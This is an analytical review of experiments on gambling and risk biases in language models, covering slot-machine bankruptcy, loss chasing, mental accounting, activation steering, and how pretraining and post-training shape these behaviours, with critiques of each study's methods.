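| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 stake | Bankrupt, chosen stake | Average chosen stake |
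|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own stakes. Some increase is inevitable, because a player with $100 needs at least ten losing spins to go bankrupt at $10 a spin, while a player who stakes everything needs only one. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies with chosen stakes came from a single large bet on the first spin, so they can't be examples of loss chasing.

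Lee and colleagues tested combinations of five optional additions to the prompt: telling the model to set its own target, telling it to maximize its reward, hinting at a hidden pattern, stating the payout, and stating the win rate. Across four of the models, the bankruptcy rate when models chose their own stakes rose from 11.5% with none of these additions to 59.0% with all five. Models still went bankrupt when the prompt stated both the payout and the win rate, although slightly less often than with other prompts that had the same number of additions.

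All six models are small or old. The four commercial models are the cheaper versions in their families, and the two open models have 8 and 9 billion parameters. Recent models followed expected value closely in coin flips with stated odds, so they may not go bankrupt at the same rates.

### After a loss and after a win

To look for loss chasing, Lee and colleagues measured how much the stake, as a share of the balance, rose from one spin to the next. When the models could choose their stakes, this share rose by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. When stakes were fixed, the average rise was 10% after a loss and zero after a win.

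The measure uses the stake as a share of the balance, which rises after a loss even when the stake stays the same. A model that bets $30 out of $100, loses, and bets another $30 has gone from staking 30% of its balance to 43%, a relative increase of 43%. If the first bet wins instead, the balance grows to $160, and the model must stake more than $48 before the measure rises. The measure therefore can't show that the models chased losses about twice as strongly as they gambled their winnings.

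The average also counts every fall as zero, so random variation pushes it up. Suppose a model with a constant balance chooses between $10 and $20 bets by tossing a coin. Its stake doubles a quarter of the time and the measure counts the other rounds as zero, so the average rise is 25%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the share can rise without a larger bet, and describe the measure as exposure to risk after a loss. Comparing dollar stakes before and after a loss, with falls included, would be a better test of chasing.

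The difference between fixed and chosen stakes is still informative, because random variation and a falling balance don't explain why the models kept playing. Llama 3.1 8B bet a total of $570 per game and lost about $60 when it chose its stakes, compared with $90 bet and about $10 lost when the stakes were fixed. Both losses were close to the 10% of each bet that the machine takes on average, so the model's bankruptcies came mostly from playing for a long time.

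### The freedom to change the stake

A model that is free to choose its stake can make larger bets, set the amount itself, and change that amount after seeing a result. Lee and colleagues first tested whether larger bets were the main cause. They gave three commercial models either a fixed stake or a choice of any stake up to that same amount.

Averaged over the three models, the bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher when models chose their stakes than when the stakes were fixed, depending on the maximum stake. With a maximum of $70, for example, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in none of the fixed-stake games but in 40% of the games where it chose its stakes, even though those stakes averaged about $21. Part of this gap arises because GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed $70 stake, but in all of the games where it could choose.

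Gemini's results are easier to compare because it bet in all 50 games under both rules. It went bankrupt in 20% of games when the stake was fixed at $70 and in 62% when it could choose any stake up to $70. When it could choose, it bet less per spin but played about twice as many spins and bet more in total. These comparisons use the prompt with all five additions. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any maximum.

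A second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, introduced the freedoms one at a time:

| Rule for the stake | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average stake | Average spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every time | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model chooses every time, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model chooses every time, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

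Letting the model choose a new stake after each result raised bankruptcy from 5% to 85%. Raising the maximum stake had little effect, as did letting the model choose one stake for the whole game. Lee and colleagues conclude that choosing again after each result increases bankruptcy because it gives the model the chance to chase losses.

The experiment does a good job of isolating the effect of letting the model choose its stake, but it may not isolate loss chasing. Under the first rule, a model that loses $70 has $30 left and can only continue by staking all of it. When the model can choose its stake again, it can continue with $5. In the main experiment, where the fixed stake was $10, Llama bet again after its first loss in 94% of games, so it doesn't generally quit after losing at a fixed stake. It seems to quit when the only bet on offer is very large compared with its remaining balance.

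The model also bet the least per spin under the rule that bankrupted it most often. Loss chasing means raising the stakes, and these results mainly show a model that wouldn't stop playing. Someone who gives an agent a budget should worry about that too, but the remedies differ. A limit on the size of each bet does little against an agent that loses its money in small amounts, whereas a limit on total spending would stop it. (An explicit instruction about expected value also reduced bankruptcy in the models most affected.)

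The slot machine game can't test the realization effect, because the balance stays in play and no win or loss is realized until the game ends. Lee and colleagues could test it by paying out the balance after a loss in half of the games and starting a new game with the same amount. The study also has no human players, so it can't show whether people would have stopped sooner or later than the models under the same rules.

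### Targets and the models' explanations

The same six models also played an investment game. In each round they could leave with their money or choose among three gambles. In the version given to the open models, one gamble had a 50% chance of returning 1.8 times the investment, another a 25% chance of 3.6 times, and the last a 10% chance of 9 times. All three lost 10% on average, so a model that preferred the last took more risk for no higher average return.

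Telling the models to set a target raised their bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling them to maximize their reward had almost no effect. With a target, the models also chose the riskiest gamble more often. Prospect theory could explain this, because a target can become the reference point. For a model with $100 and a target of $200, stopping then counts as a $100 loss, and people prefer to gamble when they face losses.

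The models may also simply have been following instructions. The slot-machine version of the prompt told the model to set a target and base its decisions on it. A model with $100 and a target of $200 can't reach the target by leaving, and in a losing game it can get there only by taking risks and being lucky. Both explanations predict that a model will gamble while it is below the target. They differ once it reaches the target, because a model following the instruction should then stop.

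The models raised targets they had stated outright in 25% to 37% of games with the target instruction and almost never without it. When Lee and colleagues counted only increases made after the balance had reached the old target, the instruction still raised the rate in all four commercial models. Playing on after reaching their own target is the closest the models' behavior comes to the house-money effect in these results, but the experiment doesn't show that they treated their winnings differently from the original $100.

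The evidence for a house money effect comes mainly from what the models wrote, and it is weak. Lee and colleagues give three examples, in which a model wants a "buffer" or a "cushion" for future rounds. The model was ahead in only one of them, with $200. In another it had its original $100, and in the third it was down to $80, so neither had any winnings to gamble with. The search for key phrases in the models' explanations had no category for house money.

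Talk of recovering losses was much more common. Letting the models choose their stakes increased it in five of the six models, and the target instruction increased it in all six. GPT-4o-mini, with $70 after a loss, set a target of $100, its original balance, as the break-even effect would predict. But a search for phrases about recovering losses also picks up warnings. For example, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that one might be tempted to bet more to recover the money faster, then warned that this could use up what was left.

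### Signals inside Gemma and Llama

Because two of the models are open, Lee and colleagues could also study their activations, the numbers a network computes while producing each answer. They used a second network to turn the activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then tried to predict the model's betting from these features, after removing the variation that the balance and the number of spins could explain.

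In the slot-machine game, the features accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in the share of its balance that Gemma bet, and 11% for Llama. For the rise in that share after a loss, they accounted for 6% for Gemma and 11% for Llama. These results are above chance, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

A signal that predicts the bet may not affect it, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. They sorted the spins by whether the model had bet more or less than usual for its balance and stage of the game. They then subtracted the average activations for cautious bets from the average for bold bets. This gave them a direction, a set of numbers they could add to the activations while the model was deciding.

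Adding this direction to six successive layers of the network raised both models' stakes more than adding random directions of the same size did. Removing it reduced Gemma's average stake from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. These results are good evidence that the direction affects how much the models bet, but weak evidence about mental accounts, because the researchers built the direction by comparing large and small bets without distinguishing wins from losses or winnings from the original money. In Gemma, adding the direction had a slightly stronger effect after a loss than after a win.

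Adding the direction that best predicted betting from the features did not raise the stakes. The researchers infer that the models use different directions for representing risk and for setting the stake, but one of their follow-up tests makes this less certain. When they fitted the same prediction to the original activations instead of the features, adding the resulting direction did raise the stakes, from about 3% of the balance at the lowest usable strength to 21% at the highest. They didn't compare this direction with random ones, but the result suggests that the first attempt failed because the features had lost important information.

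### Open and settled results in 25 models

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett test the realization effect. They gave 25 models short stories about gamblers with paper or realized gains and losses of various sizes. Each model named a bet for the next session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and rated its preference for risk from 1 to 5. The analysis pools more than 53,000 bets across the models.

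The bets changed with the earlier result, but not in the way people's bets do. They rose after large paper losses, as loss chasing would predict, but fell after small ones. They also fell after paper gains, the opposite of the house-money effect. Bets were higher after larger realized losses than after a small one, whereas people in Imas's experiments took less risk after realized losses.

The two measures of risk also conflict with each other. After paper gains, the models named smaller bets but gave higher ratings for risk. A model that treated the gain as house money should have raised both. This suggests that the answers depend on whether the model is asked for a bet or a rating, rather than on a general change in willingness to gamble.

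These comparisons measure the realization effect less cleanly than the human experiments do. In humans, the effect is the difference in risk-taking between a paper loss and a realized loss of the same size. Walsh and Barkett instead compare paper results with breaking even on paper, and realized results with a small realized loss. Models could bet more as realized losses grow and still show a realization effect, if they bet less than after equal paper losses. Pooling the 25 models could also hide a minority that behaves like humans, or average together models that react in opposite ways.

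The researchers then examined Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They gave it pairs of stories that differed in whether a result was still open or already settled, on topics from casinos to academic work. From 756 pairs, they calculated the average difference in activations at layer 18. They tested this difference on new pairs by checking whether the settled story scored higher than the open one, which would happen half the time by chance.

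It scored higher in 91% of another 756 pairs and in 26 of 28 pairs that a different model had written. The figure was 81% for the casino and finance stories that asked for a bet. So Gemma distinguishes open from settled results internally. But the signal may be broad, since words for something unfinished and something complete could produce it without any notion of a mental account.

The strength of the signal had no clear relationship to the size of the bet. Once the researchers accounted for the topic, the amounts and other features of the stories, a one-standard-deviation increase in the signal went with a bet about 5 francs higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Before that adjustment, the difference was about 84 francs. Within matched pairs, the change in the signal was almost unrelated to the change in the bet (a correlation of 0.07).

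Finally, Walsh and Barkett added the signal to the model's activations while it was answering. The average bet rose by about 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "settled" or "open", and the median change was zero at every strength. If the signal controlled the bets, the two pushes should have moved them in opposite directions. The pushes also made some answers unreadable, because the model no longer gave exactly the two numbers the prompt asked for.

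This result would mean more if the researchers had shown that the push was strong enough to have an effect. They tried to show this with a positive control, a task where the push should clearly change the answers: Gemma had to label each story as "paper" or "realized". A strong push towards "settled" raised the share of "realized" labels only from 14% to 20%, and an equal push the other way lowered it to 12%. Without any push, Gemma's labels were correct only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

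The push hardly changed whether Gemma called the stories realized, so its unchanged bets aren't good evidence that it doesn't use the distinction when betting. They would have been if the push had made it call nearly every story realized. Either the push was too weak, or Gemma doesn't use this signal even to label the stories. The control is harder still to interpret because some prompts contained the labeling instructions twice by mistake. It also used a slightly different version of the signal from the one in the betting test.

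Where the intervention is made may also matter. Walsh and Barkett changed a single layer, and only at the last position in the text. Lee and colleagues also failed to change the stakes when they intervened at a single layer. They succeeded when they built a direction from the model's own bets and added it to six layers, at every position in the prompt.

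## Whether the patterns are learned from human text

Adding a signal to a network's activations can show whether the signal affects a bet, but not how it arose in training. The usual explanation is that people dislike losses, keep money in separate mental accounts, and write about their choices, and a model trained on that writing imitates these habits. Parts of this explanation are well supported, but imitation can mean several things, and some of them fit the evidence much better than others.

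### The imitation argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Human text records people's biased choices.
2. Training a model to predict text rewards it for reproducing those choices.
3. Post-training leaves the result in place.

The record in the first premise is real but mixed. Models learn from stories of people who refused good bets, but also from textbooks that explain why sunk costs don't matter and from worked examples of expected value.

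The second premise follows from how prediction is scored. Suppose that 70% of the people in stories about a certain coin flip decline it, and a model gives "declined" a probability of q. Its average penalty is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that expects nearly everyone to accept, with q = 0.05, has a penalty of about 2.11. Training therefore pushes the model towards the human frequency, whether or not declining is sensible.

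Base models predict people's responses fairly well. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model gave to what the participant did next, and each newer generation of Qwen base models did better. However, the transcripts cover whole sessions, so a model can pick up a participant's habits from their earlier answers. The results are also averaged across tasks that include telling real words from invented ones, so they don't show that the models learned loss aversion.

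The third premise is the weakest. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people's behavior less accurately than their base versions did in almost every comparison, and most recent models weigh gains and losses almost equally in simple coin-flip bets. Imitation could still explain the patterns that remain.

### Three things a model could have learned

A model could remember famous experiments and repeat the published answers. It could play a human character, choosing as that sort of person would choose in a story. Or it could acquire a general way of valuing outcomes, something like a value function with a reference point and a λ above 1, and apply it to any sum of money. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

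| Test | Recall | Role-play | General valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | human answers to well-known questions | answers vary with who seems to be speaking | human pattern in most questions |
| New scenarios | effect shrinks or disappears | effect follows the character and setting | effect survives |
| Plain mathematics | no effect, unless the numbers are famous | little effect, with nobody to play | effect survives |
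| Direction of the effect | as published | whatever suits the character | always the human one |

A model could do all three. Articles that report a bias usually explain the correct answer too, so a model that recalls them might give either the biased answer or the correct one.

### Memorised test questions

To check for recall, an experimenter can keep the structure of a famous question and replace its content.

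Bose did this with several classic experiments. The clearest sign of recall came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, which has nothing to do with money. In it, people judge the length of lines after actors have all given the same wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B, told which experiment it was in and given an agreeable character, followed the group in 46% of trials. This fell to 4% when strings of invented symbols replaced the lines.

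Framing gave the opposite result. Naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's framing effect from 2 points to 62 in the textbook story. In an invented story, naming it raised the effect to 79. A model repeating a remembered statistic should have shown the larger effect in the textbook version. Bose suggests that the model may instead have learned a script, roughly that people in framing experiments are supposed to switch. That would still be recall, but changing the story would not remove it. The comparison used one model and one story of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 may not hold for other stories.

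Other models show the effect without being told the experiment's name, and can show it more strongly than people do. All six in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* shifted by at least 27 points when they had no information cards, while in a rough comparison, students who opened at most one card shifted by 19. (The students always saw the gain scenarios first, so the order may have affected their figure.)

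A much older puzzle gives stronger evidence against a general way of valuing outcomes. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss and doubles with each additional toss. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays $2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet people will pay only a small amount to play.

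Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the game. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them named a finite sum, and the median was $10, which looks much like a human answer. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid according to that value.

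The limited game can't be worth more than the original, because it removes the largest prizes and adds nothing. Anyone with a stable way of valuing the two games would bid no more for the limited one. The models' behavior fits a simpler rule, which is to calculate the expected value when there is a usable one and otherwise give the sort of number people give. Asking the models to answer from a human perspective often lowered their bids but mostly left this pattern in place, as did instruction tuning in pairs of base and tuned models.

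### A poor gambler and a rich one

Role-play is easiest to see when the prompt assigns a character. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each character played 50 sessions on each of three machines. On the first, a bet was equally likely to be doubled or lost. On the second, the chance of winning was 35%, and on the third it rose after each loss. The model didn't know the odds and could stop at any time, with a limit of 50 rounds.

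The poor character lasted an average of 37.4 rounds, and its median session ran the full 50. The rich character lasted an average of 1.1 rounds, but it played less than that because the count includes the round in which it stopped. Its median bet was $0, so it usually left without betting.

Dubedy interprets this as prospect theory: the poor character gambles because it sees itself as already in the domain of losses. But the prompts gave the characters different goals as well as different balances. The rich character had $10,000 and was told to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, while the poor one had $50 and was told to take calculated risks to improve its situation. A model could produce most of the difference by following these instructions.

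Prospect theory also doesn't predict this difference without a further assumption. If each character's reference point is its starting balance, a loss-averse player refuses an even chance to double or lose a stake, whether rich or poor. The poor character has a reason to gamble only if its reference point is some higher level of wealth, and the prompt doesn't give one.

The model's behavior across rounds is also consistent with acting out a fixed role. The poor character rated the risk almost the same throughout, with a correlation of 0.03 between its rating and the round number, although its balance and its knowledge of the machine were changing. Dubedy accepts that the model may be completing a stereotype of poor and rich people, but adds that a stereotype and a theory may be hard to tell apart if they predict the same behavior. Giving both characters the same goal, or swapping their goals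 while keeping their balances, would help to distinguish the two.

Assigning a model a character can reverse an effect. When Bose named the framing experiment and described gpt-oss-120B as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the model gambled more under the gain wording, the opposite of the human pattern. The reversal was 32 points in the textbook story and 46 in the invented one. The model seems to have played a contrarian who knows what the experimenter expects and does the opposite, which requires both recall and role-play.

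These characters represent types of people more than individuals. Binz and colleagues gave models facts about each real participant, such as age, nationality and education, but this hardly improved predictions of that participant's choices. So when a model gambles like a poor man in a story, its choices aren't good evidence of how any particular poor man gambles.

### Gift cards, photographs and restaurant reviews

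Context can shift a model's choice even when the prompt doesn't reproduce a famous experiment or assign the model a character. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. One pair of cues tested mental accounting directly by having the shopper pay with a gift card or from a checking account, keeping any unspent balance in both cases. Another pair described the purchase as a treat or as routine.

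Every model chose the premium product more often under the cues that encourage people to indulge. On average, paying by gift card raised the rate by 36% relative to the checking account, and calling the purchase a treat raised it by 248%. The products were new, so the models couldn't have remembered the answers. But the researchers also tested an explanation of why people behave this way. In that theory, a shopper values a product as

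α_Q × quality − α_P × price

and an indulgent setting raises the weight on quality (α_Q) relative to the weight on price (α_P). If models work like this, the cue should make them respond more to better quality and less to higher prices.

Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue did both. Another 62% did one of the two, and 12% did neither. If each response were equally likely to move either way, about 25% would do both by chance, so the evidence for the full human pattern is poor. The models weren't choosing at random, since they consistently preferred lower prices and better quality. The cues seem to push them towards the premium product by some other route. (The comparison is with a theory of human choice, and is only as good as that theory.)

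That route may be association, since people who write about treating themselves often write about expensive things. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) found a similar effect with pictures unrelated to the decision. Eight GPT models chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10 and a bad one 25%, and the models had to infer which kind they had from six rounds of results. Before each choice, a model looked at a photograph and described the memories it brought to mind. The instructions stated that the picture was irrelevant.

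Cheerful pictures led to more stock purchases. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups, from most negative to most positive, and found that each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get an effect of 16.8 points, but there are only nine steps between the lowest and highest groups, so about 15 points is more accurate.

The pictures hardly changed the models' stated probability that the stock was good, which stayed close to the correct figure. If that probability is p, the stock's expected payoff is 10p − 5, so a model that maximises expected value should buy only when

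10p − 5 > 3, or p > 0.8

The models' average estimate was 49%, yet they bought the stock 46% of the time. Their estimates didn't determine their choices, even when they were explicitly told to use those estimates as the only input.

Part of the contrast between choices and probabilities comes from the order of the questions. In the main experiment, the choice came soon after the picture, and the probability question came only after the model had seen the stock's payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the picture, the picture had a small effect on the model's estimate too.

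A model's choice depended more on what it wrote about a picture than on the picture itself. When the same photograph produced a more cheerful recollection, the model was more likely to buy the stock. Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented texts that were either positive or negative. A copy trained on positive financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for one trained on negative news. Training on restaurant reviews had a weaker effect in the same direction, 51% against 42%.

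Zheng adapted the investment task from a published experiment with people, so recall of that experiment might explain some of the pictures' effect. It can't easily explain why reading about good dinners makes a model buy shares. A stable value function can't easily explain either effect, because neither pictures nor dinners change the stock's payoffs. A model that has learned which words and moods go together in human writing would behave this way without copying anyone's loss aversion. The pictures had less effect on the GPT-5 models than on older ones.

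### Two models with their instruction data swapped

None of these experiments shows at which stage of training a model learned its habits. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo is usually instruction-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, which combines more than a thousand language tasks.

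The researchers trained each model on each dataset. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, numbers that determine things like the order of the training examples, which produced 12 models. To save computing power, they used a method that adds a small set of trainable weights to the network, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

They then measured 32 biases in each model and compared the scores to see which models were similar. Thirty of the biases came from the business scenarios in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. The other two were a preference for guaranteed outcomes and a tendency to judge arguments by whether their conclusions are believable.

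Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap completely. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed the same order, with 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for instruction data, though this comparison used scores for individual scenarios. All these scores are low, so although pretraining matters more than instruction data, it leaves much unexplained.

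The separate scores also differ from the overall result. The table gives the average over three seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Itzhak and colleagues treat anything between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

| Model and instruction data | Loss aversion | Mental accounting | Endowment effect | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.31) | −0.21 (−0.36 to −0.09) | −0.55 (−0.66 to −0.49) | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) |
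| OLMo, Flan | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.31) | −0.15 (−0.27 to 0.00) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.30) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.22) | −0.06 (−0.16 to 0.00) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) |
| T5, Flan | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.21 to 0.18) | −0.18 (−0.51 to 0.34) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |

The framing effect depends on the pretrained model, and is strong in both versions of OLMo and weak in both versions of T5. Loss aversion depends instead on the instruction data. It appears on average in both models after training on Tulu-2 and in neither after Flan. The mental-accounting effect changes sign between combinations of model and instruction data, and for T5 trained on Flan, even between seeds. The endowment effect is negative on average for every combination, the reverse of the human pattern. So the general conclusion that the biases come from pretraining doesn't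 hold for loss aversion, and the mental-accounting effect is hardly stable enough to explain.

Even the loss-aversion result is fragile. The standard version of OLMo, fully trained on Tulu-2, scores −0.02, compared with 0.19 for the copies in the experiment. The benchmark's loss-aversion test also counts some correct refusals as biased.

A more basic problem with using this experiment to support imitation is that OLMo and T5 both learned from human text, so this shared fact can't explain a difference between them. The difference may come from which text each model saw, but the models also differ in size and design. The experiment suggests that the cause precedes instruction tuning, but it doesn't show that the cause was people's biases in the text.

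The base models showed little bias on the three measures for which Itzhak and colleagues report base-model scores. All six scores were between −0.03 and 0.09, compared with a range of −0.32 to 0.53 after the usual full instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that the biases are already present in the base models but not yet visible. Alternatively, base models may not answer questions reliably enough to show a bias. In either case, a general way of valuing outcomes should be easier to detect than these biases were.

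Other base models also provide little support for it. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that standard utility functions fit the behavior of instruction-tuned models, but none of the functions tested fit the base models. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger base model, rated gains more strongly than equal losses, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

The models in the swapping experiment are also small and old. T5 dates from around 2020 and OLMo-7B from 2024, and the trained versions got only about half the questions right on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The experiment didn't include reasoning training or learning from human preferences.

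### A model trained only on arithmetic

Human-like values may not require human prose. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) built a language model with about 10 million parameters and trained it on a million equations such as 0.5\*100=+50. The training data contained no sentences, and so no descriptions of people afraid of losing money.

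One version of the training data had all numbers in the range equally often, while the other had them as often as they occur in everyday life. Zhu and colleagues took the everyday frequency of sums of money from payments out of UK bank accounts, where small amounts are far more common than large ones. For probabilities, they used the frequency of English phrases that describe them, and these probabilities cluster near 0 and 1.

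The model can't choose between gambles, so the researchers gave it the expected-value calculation for each option and recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers in its last layer. They then fitted a regression to predict how often people had chosen each option. For a large collection of human choices between gambles, the results were:

| Basis of the prediction | Variation in human choices explained |
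|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, everyday frequencies | 70.8% |
| Arithmetic model, equal frequencies | 69.3% |
| Same network before training | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, embeddings of the question in words | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 14.2% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |

The comparison with prospect theory is uneven because the regression could use three lists of 320 numbers for each problem, whereas prospect theory has only a few parameters. The untrained network is a fairer comparison because the regression has just as many numbers to use. Training on arithmetic raised the figure by about 50 percentage points, so the embeddings had gained something relevant to human choice.

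Zhu and colleagues also compressed the embedding for each sum of money from −300 to +300 into one number and plotted the results, this time without fitting anything to human choices. In the model trained on everyday frequencies, the curve flattened as gains and losses grew, and it was steeper for losses than for gains. The best fit of prospect theory's value function had λ = 1.4 and exponents of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, but the curve had jumps that this smooth function doesn't capture.

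The curve may flatten because a network that sees small sums much more often than large ones has more reason to learn the difference between $5 and $10 than between $255 and $260. It is less obvious why the curve should be steeper for losses.

The model trained on equal frequencies had a less human-like value curve than the one trained on everyday frequencies. The two versions predicted people's choices almost equally well, differing by less than two points. A network can therefore predict human choices well without having a particularly human value curve.

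A model can acquire human-like values this way without copying biased prose, though humans still influence it, because bank payments and probability phrases are records of human life. Zhu and colleagues did not show that large models acquire them this way. Llama 3's embeddings had fewer human-like distortions. Its own choices also predicted people's choices far worse than its embeddings did, so a network can contain information about human choices without using it to choose.

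Zhu and colleagues propose that some human biases come from errors in calculating expected values. A purely mathematical problem can test this in large models if it leaves the choice open. Payne's symbolic version didn't leave it open, because it fixed the value of every gain and loss in advance. Zheng repeated a better test that the economist Ryan Oprea had designed for people. It pairs each lottery with a "mirror" that pays the lottery's expected value for certain, but leaves the chooser to work out how much that is. The mirror has no risk, so neither risk aversion nor the thrill of a gamble can affect how much it is worth.

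GPT-4o nevertheless valued the mirrors much as it valued the lotteries. In both, it showed the fourfold pattern that prospect theory predicts, which includes overvaluing small chances of a gain and undervaluing large ones. Telling it to reason step by step didn't remove the pattern. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, showed a much weaker pattern in both tasks. If some of the bias comes from poor calculation, better arithmetic could remove that part even if the training text contains just as much human bias.

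## What alignment and reasoning training change

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it not only in arithmetic but also to follow instructions, avoid harm and give answers that raters like. Any of these stages could change how the model treats risk and loss. The natural test is to compare a model before and after a stage, but the two versions usually differ by more than that stage.

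### Instruction tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind using models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families. Of the three biases they tested, only the certainty effect, an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes, clearly concerns monetary risk.

In one version of their question, a model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other, it chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second version multiplies both probabilities by four. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, then

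0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000) exactly when 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000)

so someone who follows expected utility ranks the options the same way both times. Many people instead take the $4,000 gamble in the first version and the certain $3,000 in the second. The bias score is the share of answers that pick $3,000 when it is certain, minus the share that pick it when it isn't.

| Family | Base model | After instruction tuning | After human feedback as well |
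|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | not tested |

The score rose in all three families, as did belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Results were mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior third option changes the choice between the other two. T5's score rose from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy favored the cheaper product, but fell from 0.02 to −0.18 when it favored the more expensive one.

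A base model that scores zero isn't necessarily rational, because a model that always picks the first option listed also scores zero: its choices don't depend on the odds. The researchers had to measure the two kinds of model differently, reading the tuned models' written answers but comparing the probabilities that the base models gave to a fixed list of answers. They also kept the prizes and odds close to the published originals, so a tuned model could have been recalling a textbook example.

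The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that tuning can make a bias visible, but it doesn't test loss aversion, because none of the gambles involves a loss. Prospect theory explains the certainty effect through probability weighting rather than the loss-aversion parameter λ. Loss aversion varied with the instruction data in a later experiment that swapped datasets, but that result was fragile.

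### Harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Companies often say they want post-training to make a model harmless, helpful and honest. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested how training for these values affects risk-taking. They trained three copies of a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, each on about 60 short dialogues for one value, and a fourth copy on all three sets.

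The researchers asked each model 180 times whether, as an investor, it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. They also asked it 100 times how much of $10 it would put on a bet with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The percentages exclude refusals.

| Training | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-loving | Average stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.6% | 4.0% | 81.5% | $6.98 |
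| Harmlessness | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | $5.00 |
| Helpfulness | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.0% | $4.98 |
| Honesty | 32.9% | 65.8% | 1.3% | $4.62 |
| All three | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | $1.82 |

The copy trained on all three values changed far more than the others. Its training also included about three times as many examples, so the larger change could come from the amount of training rather than the combination of values.

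These results show risk aversion, which is not the same as loss aversion. A stake of s wins or loses s with equal odds, so its expected value is zero. For someone with wealth w and logarithmic utility, the bet is worth

½ ln(w + s) + ½ ln(w − s) = ½ ln(w² − s²)

which falls as s grows. For someone who follows prospect theory, leaving out probability weighting, it is worth

½s^α − ½λs^α = ½(1 − λ)s^α

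which is negative whenever λ is above 1. Both people should stake nothing, so a smaller stake can't show which of them the model resembles. And because the bet earns nothing on average, the caution is free.

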